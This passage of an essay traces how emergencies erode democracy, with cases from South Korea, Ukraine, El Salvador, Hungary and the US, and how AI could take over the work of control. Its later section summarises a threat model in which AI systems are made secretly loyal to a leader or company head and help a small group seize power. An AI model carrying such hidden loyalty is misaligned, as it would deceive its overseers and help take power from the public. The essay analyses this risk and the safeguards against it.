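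Yoon's trials are still going on. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for bypassing members of his cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In February another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. The ruling on his appeal is due on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

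In a third case, Yoon was accused of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The case supports the pessimists' suspicion that leaders will manufacture fear when they need it. But no clash with North Korea followed, so most South Koreans could see no sign of the emergency they were resisting. Many also remembered the military governments of the 1970s and 1980s. Their conduct that night is weaker evidence of how they would act during a real attack.

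### Protest during a real war

Ukraine has been under martial law, which bans mass gatherings and postpones elections, since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. On July 22, 2025, parliament voted by 263 to 13 to let the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, take over cases from the two main anti-corruption agencies. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day and said the agencies had to be cleared of Russian influence. The security service had arrested two agency employees the day before on suspicion of such influence.

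That evening people protested near Zelensky's office and in Lviv, Dnipro and Odesa. These were the first large protests against the government since the invasion, and the police let them go ahead. Two days later Zelensky proposed a new law to restore the agencies' independence, and on July 31 parliament passed it by 331 to 0. Many deputies must have voted for both laws, which suggests that they were following the president and the public mood rather than their own convictions.

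The European Union, which Ukraine depends on for money and hopes to join, also objected at once, and nobody can say whether the protesters or the EU would have succeeded alone. In November 2025 the agencies used their independence to expose an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million in the nuclear power industry. Two ministers lost their jobs and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned.

Ukrainians accepted some wartime restrictions and objected to others. In September 2025 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 63% wanted elections only after the war had completely ended. They were willing to wait because elections are hard to hold under missile attack, but many objected to weakening the agencies that investigate the government. In effect they were judging restrictions by whether each one was necessary and whether people kept the power to reverse it. This is good evidence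 against the idea that frightened people stop distinguishing between restrictions.

### El Salvador's state of exception

Gangs killed 87 people in El Salvador over three days in March 2022. At President Nayib Bukele's request, the legislature declared a 30-day state of exception. Police no longer had to tell people why they were being arrested or let them see a lawyer promptly, and could hold them for 15 days instead of three before a first hearing. Legislators have kept renewing it. They passed the 56th extension with 57 votes in October 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026).

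Arrests had passed 93,000 by September, about one for every 70 inhabitants, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Officials call everyone arrested a gang member, but Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people, close to a tenth of those arrested by then. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

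The country has also become much safer. Official figures show 1,147 killings in 2021, 495 in 2022, 154 in 2023 and 114 in 2024. News Millenium's *Aprueban prórroga de régimen de excepción para continuar combate a pandillas* (2026) reports an official count of 1,137 days without a homicide between March 2022 and late June 2026, or nearly three days in four. The official figures leave out some deaths, such as those of suspected gang members whom the police shoot. The murder rate had already fallen by more than 80% between 2015 and 2021, before the state of exception. Part of that decline may have come from secret deals with the gangs, which the U.S. Treasury accused Bukele's government of making. Even so, residents of many poor neighborhoods can now cross streets that gangs used to control, and shopkeepers no longer pay the gangs for permission to trade.

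Bukele used his popularity to stay in power. The constitution had barred him from a second consecutive term, but in 2021 his legislators replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, and the new judges let him run. He won about 85% of the vote in February 2024. On July 31, 2025, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen terms from five years to six and eliminate the runoff. His vice-president said in November 2026 that the state of exception would end "when the people want", according to Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026).

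### Fear, gratitude or silence

Polls regularly put Bukele's approval above 80%. Fear of the gangs, the explanation pessimists would expect, does not fit well on its own. In other countries, support for rights recovered as danger faded, but in El Salvador, support for Bukele stayed high while killings almost disappeared. People may be judging how dangerous the country would become if the government released the prisoners. If so, each quiet month makes the policy look more successful but no less necessary, and calm may not restore the public's attachment to its rights.

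Gratitude for safety probably explains much of Bukele's support, but the state of exception can't account for all of it, because pollsters found approval of about 80% or more before it began in March 2022. His early popularity came in large part from disgust with the two parties that had governed since the civil war, and from his handling of the pandemic.

Some respondents may also be afraid to answer honestly. In a 2025 survey by the Central American University in San Salvador, about 58% thought that someone who criticized the government could well suffer for it. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. They show half the respondents three names and ask only how many of these people they support. The other half answer the same question about the same three names and the president's, so nobody has to say whether they support the president. If the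 first group supports 1.2 people on average and the second 2.0, the difference suggests that 80% support the president.

Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* and found that about 80% supported Putin, within ten percentage points of the answers to direct questions. If polls in El Salvador overstated Bukele's approval by ten points, around three-quarters of the public would still approve of him. His share of the 2024 vote, which was held by secret ballot, also closely matched the polls, although only about half of registered voters took part.

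So most of the approval is probably sincere, but it is harder to say whether it is well informed. In 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who investigated government corruption, and dozens of journalists left the country. People who never hear about deaths in prison can't take them into account, and polls can't show what they would think if they knew. Polls also average the views of a population that mostly gained safety, while the harm fell heavily on poor young men and their families. Approval will mean more if Salvadorans can withdraw it, and Bukele's control of the courts, the legislature and the election rules makes that difficult.

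### Hungary's long emergency

Hungary's emergency, officially a "state of danger", lasted six years. Orbán's government issued more than 1,000 decrees under it, and over a hundred of them had no visible connection with the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. In February 2026, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, reported that a decree had ended pending court cases over money that local governments, including Budapest's, had to pay to the state.

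The emergency was still in force when Hungary voted on April 12, 2026. Orbán's party, Fidesz, campaigned on fear of Ukraine and the European Union. The International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field", with biased media and heavy misuse of public resources. Turnout reached a record 79.6%. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.18% of the vote to 38.61% for Fidesz and its ally, according to CGTN's *NEO confirms landslide Tisza Party victory in Hungary election* (2026). Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). This gave it a two-thirds majority, which Fidesz had repeatedly won under the same electoral system.

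The result shows that voters can remove a government that has tilted the rules in its own favor, and that a campaign of fear can fail. It does not show that Hungarians had tired of emergency rule in particular, since the observers also list prices, corruption and poor public services among voters' concerns. Elites also contributed to the result, because several smaller opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote.

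Ending the emergency would have made about 160 decrees lapse overnight, so Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend it until the end of May, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). Fidesz refused, and on May 9 the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law, including price caps on fuel and relief for farmers. This is a mild version of the ratchet effect, though legislators can now debate and repeal these rules. Magyar's government has also kept a separate migration emergency that dates from 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) criticizes its extension to December 31 on the grounds that the conditions that might justify it do not exist.

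The new government has moved quickly against Orbán's system. In July it abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated foreign-funded critics, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026). Parliament also ended the terms of the media regulator's leaders early. Many Hungarians support these efforts, but Hanson (2026) reports in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* that analysts warn of a backlash. Orbán's appointees can obstruct Magyar for years if he leaves them in place, but each time his two-thirds majority removes one, it becomes easier for the next two-thirds majority to remove officials too.

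### Troops in American cities

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines there over the governor's objections. In August he declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., although violent crime there had fallen to its lowest level in 30 years. He took control of the city's police for a month and put the Guard on the streets. He then tried to send troops to Portland and Chicago.

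Public reaction depended on the question and on who was answering. In a *Washington Post* poll that August, 79% of Washington's residents opposed what Trump had done in their city. In a national AP-NORC poll the same month, 55% of Americans thought it acceptable for the military and the Guard to help the police in large cities, but only about a third would let the federal government take over a city's police. The gap between Washington and the country looks like another case of people accepting losses that fall on others, though partisanship may explain much of it, since about nine in ten Washington voters had supported Trump's opponent in 2024.

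Millions of people took part in the "No Kings" protests against Trump in June and October 2025, probably between 1% and 2% of the US population each time. Courts did more than the protests to directly stop his National Guard deployments. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard around Chicago, and a week later he announced that he was withdrawing it from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. In February 2026 the Court also ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not allow him to impose tariffs.

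Washington is different because the president commands its Guard and Congress has the final say over its laws. *Washington grapples with a National Guard deployment extended until 2029* (Fields, 2026) reports that residents and officials regard the longer deployment as an attempt to limit the autonomy of a heavily Democratic city. Even some Democratic governors sent troops for the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. *Democratic-led states face backlash over National Guard deployments in Washington* (Fields and Ellgren, 2026) reports local critics' complaints that these troops were being drawn into the open-ended deployment. Civic groups asked Michigan's governor to bring her troops home.

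*Poll quantifies effects of Trump's DC takeover* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that by September 2026 four in ten residents said the military presence had affected them adversely. If opposition was still near 79%, many opponents had not been harmed themselves. This suggests that people sometimes object to a measure on principle or on behalf of their neighbors, although the two polls were a year apart and asked different questions.

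### Why six cases can't give a rate

In five of these six cases, the public, the courts or both reversed at least part of the loss. This doesn't mean that people reverse five losses in six, because all six cases are well known, and well-known cases are a biased sample. Suppose that of 100 emergencies, 75 end quietly, 15 cause lasting losses and 10 provoke dramatic resistance. If writers cover all 10 cases of resistance, 10 of the lasting losses and 5 of the quiet endings, lasting losses will make up 40% of the cases readers learn about but only 15% of all the emergencies.

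The result also depends on when the cases are counted. A researcher who studied India in 1976 or Hungary in 2025 would have recorded an unreversed loss of democracy. El Salvador's state of exception may end unexpectedly, and Hungary's recovery may fail. A fair estimate requires choosing cases by a rule that ignores their outcomes, and following them long enough to see whether losses and recoveries last.

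### How often countries recover

Marina Nord and colleagues applied such a rule in *When autocratization is reversed* (2025). They identified every substantial decline in democracy since 1900, including those in countries that were already autocracies, and counted how many soon gave way to a recovery, which they call a U-turn. About 52% of all the declines ended in a U-turn, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. In 90% of the U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

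Boese and colleagues found that only 19 of 96 declines in democracies stopped short of a breakdown. Their result is compatible with the U-turn finding because the two studies measure different things. A country whose democracy collapses and returns four years later counts as a failure in Boese and colleagues' study and as a U-turn in the other. The U-turn count is better for judging whether a loss is permanent, though people who lived through those four years might reasonably prefer the count that records the breakdown.

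But recoveries often don't last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr examined countries that had apparently recovered since the mid-1990s and found that nearly 90% of the recoveries were short-lived. If the two results applied to the same countries, 73 of every 100 declines would turn around, but only seven or eight of those recoveries would last. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the studies chose their cases differently. A relapse can be much milder than a return to dictatorship. South Korea recovered after mass protests led to President Park Geun-hye's removal in 2017 and declined again under Yoon, but it remained democratic enough to remove him too.

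Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, argues that each great wave of new democracies, in 1848 and after both world wars, was followed by many failures because overthrowing a dictator is easier than building lasting courts and parties. On this account, much of today's backsliding was predictable. Berman finds the trouble in old, rich democracies more surprising at first sight, and blames it on rising inequality and citizens dividing into hostile camps. Neither inequality nor division ends when an emergency does, which may be one reason recoveries are fragile.

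### Whether peaceful protest still works

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all aimed at overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or winning independence. Campaigns that were mainly non-violent succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Non-violent campaigns attracted far more people, including relatives and friends of the soldiers and officials whose obedience the government needed.

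Non-violent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. One reason may be that non-violent campaigns have become smaller. At their peak, those in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth also thinks that organizers rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to call through social media, and too little on strikes and other actions that put more pressure on a government. Governments have meanwhile learned to watch organizers online and to wait until crowds get tired.

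These rates don't apply directly to most of the cases here. Ukraine's protesters wanted to keep their government and change one law, which is an easier demand to grant. Seoul's crowd was tiny by Chenoweth's standards, since even 5,000 people would have been only about 0.01% of South Korea's population. The crowd mattered because it gathered within an hour or two at the one building where lawmakers could legally end martial law. Few constitutions make it so clear where protesters should go.

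## What changes if AI does the work of control

Martial law failed in Seoul partly because some officers did as little as they could to enforce it. A president who could have given his orders to machines would not have needed those officers. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the watching and sorting of people that repression requires, and some researchers expect it to eventually do the arresting and guarding too.

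### Where rulers need people

AI would change enforcement more than any other step of the pessimistic argument, because enforcement has always needed clerks, policemen and jailers. People can be frightened, or indifferent to their neighbors' losses, with or without AI. The public could also find it harder to reverse a loss if the government depended less on people. Strikes hurt a government because the economy needs workers, and large peaceful campaigns often succeed by winning over soldiers and officials. Courts and legislatures would keep their legal powers, but their decisions would achieve little if nobody had to obey them.

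AI could quickly reduce the number of people a government needs for control, for example in surveillance. To listen to an hour of conversation a day from each of East Germany's roughly 16 million inhabitants, the Stasi would have needed two million employees working eight-hour shifts. If software could transcribe and assess an hour of speech for a hypothetical one cent, the same work would cost $160,000 a day. A government can buy more computers far more easily than it can recruit two million people. It would still have to deal with everyone the software flagged, including many innocent people.

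### The forecast of AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They assume far more capable AI than existed when they wrote, with systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

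They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly insist that military and government systems obey him above all. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to others they help design, including military ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack an army's robots or to build secret weapons, which could work even against an army that had automated nothing.

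A plotter might need to control only a small share of military AI systems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it already has. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so a small force that takes the radio station and meets no resistance can win over a much larger one. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That 90% could therefore fail in much the same way as the Catholic deputies of 1933, who waited to see what the others would do.

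Davidson and his co-authors expect people to scrutinize military systems closely, so they do not think AI will obey leaders slavishly by default. They worry most about a crisis, such as a war or a pandemic, that could give a head of state a reason to deploy new systems quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight.

### Objections to the forecast

Armies and ministries take years to buy and install new equipment, and people would notice the robots arriving, so legislators would have time to act. Davidson and his co-authors reply that rivalry between countries will push governments to move faster, and that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. This reply is weaker than it looks, because those battalions won when other soldiers thought the coup had already succeeded, and soldiers who saw robots surrounding their parliament might not think so.

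A government could also divide control, for instance by buying from several suppliers and requiring several officials to approve any use of force. If each of three officials had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all three would join would be one in a thousand. It would be much higher if the plotter were a president who had appointed all three for their loyalty.

One objection is that engineers could build AI to refuse unlawful orders. If each of a thousand soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing, about a hundred will refuse, and their commander can send the other nine hundred. A thousand copies of one AI model will tend to all refuse or all obey. AI could therefore be a stronger check than any conscript army or no check at all, depending on how well the model is designed. Even if it is designed well, anyone able to retrain it can also train it to obey unlawful orders.

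An AI that obeyed the law would not always protect democratic principles, either. During India's Emergency, parliament and the Supreme Court gave way to the government, so an AI that followed the law as they stated it would have kept detainees in prison. Human officials can at least delay or ignore an order that is legal but wrong, though most of India's did not.

### Rules for governments that use AI

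Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later essay, turns from coups to the AI that governments are already buying. It proposes that:

- officials log every government use of AI and keep the logs as federal records;
- software alerts a court or a congressional committee to suspicious activity;
- no single person commands more than a limited amount of autonomous force, and some uses need several people's approval;
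- developers train government systems to follow the law and not just instructions, with Congress deciding where to require this;
- whistleblowers in national security agencies can speak to Congress.

The essay suggests attaching such rules to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It also argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people, because it automatically leaves records. That seems right for who gave an order and when, but it is less certain for why a system did something, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its behavior. Logs help only if somebody outside the executive reads them, and the essay acknowledges that legislatures often lack the access and staff to do so. AI companies can't easily fill the gap, because government contracts often forbid them to keep data.

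### Objecting before anything has gone wrong

If the forecast is even partly right, the public's best chance to object would come earlier than it used to. The officers in Seoul could decide what to do on the night itself. Once machines did that work, people would have to object when a government first bought the machines, perhaps years before anyone misused them. Objecting that early takes less courage than facing soldiers, but more foresight. Pessimists have usually doubted people's courage, but the bigger problem here may be that a new system seems useful and has not yet hurt anyone.

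Consent to those early purchases would then matter more than it does now. Governments usually ask for that consent in the name of safety, which is also the reason people have been most willing to give up rights.

### Six systems already in use

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the history of six AI systems from their conception to their current use.

| System | Where | Official purpose | What became of it |
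|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license plate cameras | United States | Public safety | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Public safety | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying militants | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Security | Expanding |
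| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Expanding |

Officials or companies justified four of the six systems on grounds of public safety or law enforcement, and three of those four followed a security crisis. Moscow, however, introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, with no mention of danger. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Residents who had protested in the past also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had happened.

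Keeping a person in charge did not always provide a check. The Israeli military said that analysts reviewed the targets Lavender recommended, but according to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. In the United States, police must record why they search Flock's database, but the reasons they give are often too vague for an auditor to use. People can therefore stop refusing long before robots replace them, if they get used to approving whatever the software suggests.

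Sania and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation. They left features that restrain authoritarian practices for later research and looked for features that help them. Their study shows that such helpful features are present in democracies as well as autocracies, but not how common they are. The encouraging case is Amsterdam, which abandoned SlimmeCheck after several audits. During testing, the developers had found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

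### Security exceptions and technical defenses

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to a "security exception" that has long let security agencies in democracies avoid the rules that bind the rest of government. For example, the European Union's AI Act exempts national security. AI gives those agencies better tools. Companies that sell surveillance equipment add commercial pressure, and can withhold details of how it works as trade secrets.

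They want computer scientists to work on three kinds of defense. The first is stronger privacy protection, such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to data that the results reveal little about any one person. The second is reliable explanations of how a system reached a decision, ideally with a guarantee that a trait such as ethnicity had at most a slight effect. The third is tools that citizens can use themselves, such as software that scrambles their faces in images.

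All three have weaknesses, which Barez and colleagues largely acknowledge. Privacy protection makes systems less accurate, and it can't stop a government from requiring people to have cameras. Explanations help most where a court is willing to listen. Face-scrambling tools work without the government's cooperation, but they can fail when the surveillance software improves, and a government can ban them.

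### How facial recognition spread in Britain

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a police watchlist. After riots in the summer of 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to use it more widely, and a year later the government announced ten vans for seven police forces, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The government has since planned 40 more. A consultation on a proper legal framework for the technology ended only in February 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. Until Parliament acts, the police are relying on what POST calls a patchwork of laws and regulations.

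POST cites a 2025 Home Office survey in which 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 64% also supported the 40 new facial recognition vans. It also reports that 53% would accept less privacy in public places if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% put ordinary citizens' privacy first.

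Support looks less solid in other polls. In May 2025, 49% of Scots were comfortable with live facial recognition and 48% were uncomfortable, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports a poll in which more than three in five Britons feared the technology would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60% considered it a step towards a surveillance state. If about 60% think so and 64% want more vans, at least 24% must hold both opinions. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different polls, but it suggests that many people see the danger and accept it anyway.

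People have not come to trust the police more with facial recognition as it has become familiar. In a January 2026 survey in England and Wales, almost 80% were comfortable with the police using it to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted them to use it responsibly, Policing Insight reports. When the same researchers surveyed people across the UK in 2020, the figures were 79% and 63%, according to the University of Reading. Distrust made Americans less willing to trade liberty for security after September 11, but in these surveys distrust grew while support for the technology stayed the same. One likely reason is that few people expect to be on a watchlist.

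Attitudes elsewhere depend on the country and on what the cameras do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2019 survey in which 67% of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people who thought the technology improved security were much more likely to accept it. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found that Chinese, European and American road users rated ordinary traffic cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered the ratings only among Europeans and Americans. All three groups disliked a version that publicly shamed offenders.

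These surveys covered ordinary crime and traffic. In an emergency, people would probably accept more surveillance, as they did with phone tracking in 2020, but nobody knows whether they would accept AI that monitored everyone's conversations.

### A supplier that refused

An AI developer can try to refuse a government's demands on the public's behalf, as the American company Anthropic did in 2026. It had supplied its AI model Claude to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough, because AI changes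 what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. On that day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held in August that the government was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

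A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate decision, under a different law, to exclude Claude from the department's systems. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

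The appeals ruling is bad news for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse improper orders. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the judges counted this as evidence of a security risk. The California court had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly with the government to fix the problem. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants government contracts will have a reason to build AI that refuses fewer requests.

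Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was also weaker than it sounds, because it was only a contract term. The California court found that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. A government can replace a supplier that refuses, as Major Trapp replaced the men who stepped out. But a company's refusal is more public than a policeman's, and former judges, retired officers and employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in court.

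The government also had a democratic argument. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. A law against AI-driven mass surveillance would answer this argument, because the refusal would come from elected legislators.

### Whether AI would help rulers or citizens more

Some writers go much further than Davidson and his co-authors and expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to end liberal democracy by default. They reason that whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition, including the army, so elections and rights would survive only with that person's permission. This would be true, they argue, even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted and even if a democracy built it first. They see two ways liberal democracy might survive. AI might improve slowly and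 stay widely distributed, so that nobody got far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Or developers might build a superintelligence that protected democracy even against them, but then nobody could correct it if the developers had made a mistake.

The conclusion follows if one system gains an overwhelming lead, and current evidence cannot show whether that will happen. It also has little bearing on the years before then, when several companies and countries would have powerful AI.

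Optimists think that in those years AI could do as much for citizens as for governments. Organizing takes time and skill that most people don't have. An AI assistant could find others with the same complaint, read through thousands of pages of government contracts, or help someone answer a lawsuit meant to silence them. It could also help plan the strikes that Chenoweth thinks protest movements neglect. Forethought's later essay proposes public trackers of emergency declarations and government AI purchases, and better tools for private communication, though it notes that plotters could use those tools too.

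This is also mostly a forecast. The assistants would have to work for their users rather than for the companies or governments that supplied them, or they could become another means of surveillance. They would be most useful while governments still depended on people, because even a well-organized strike does little harm to a government that can replace the strikers with machines.
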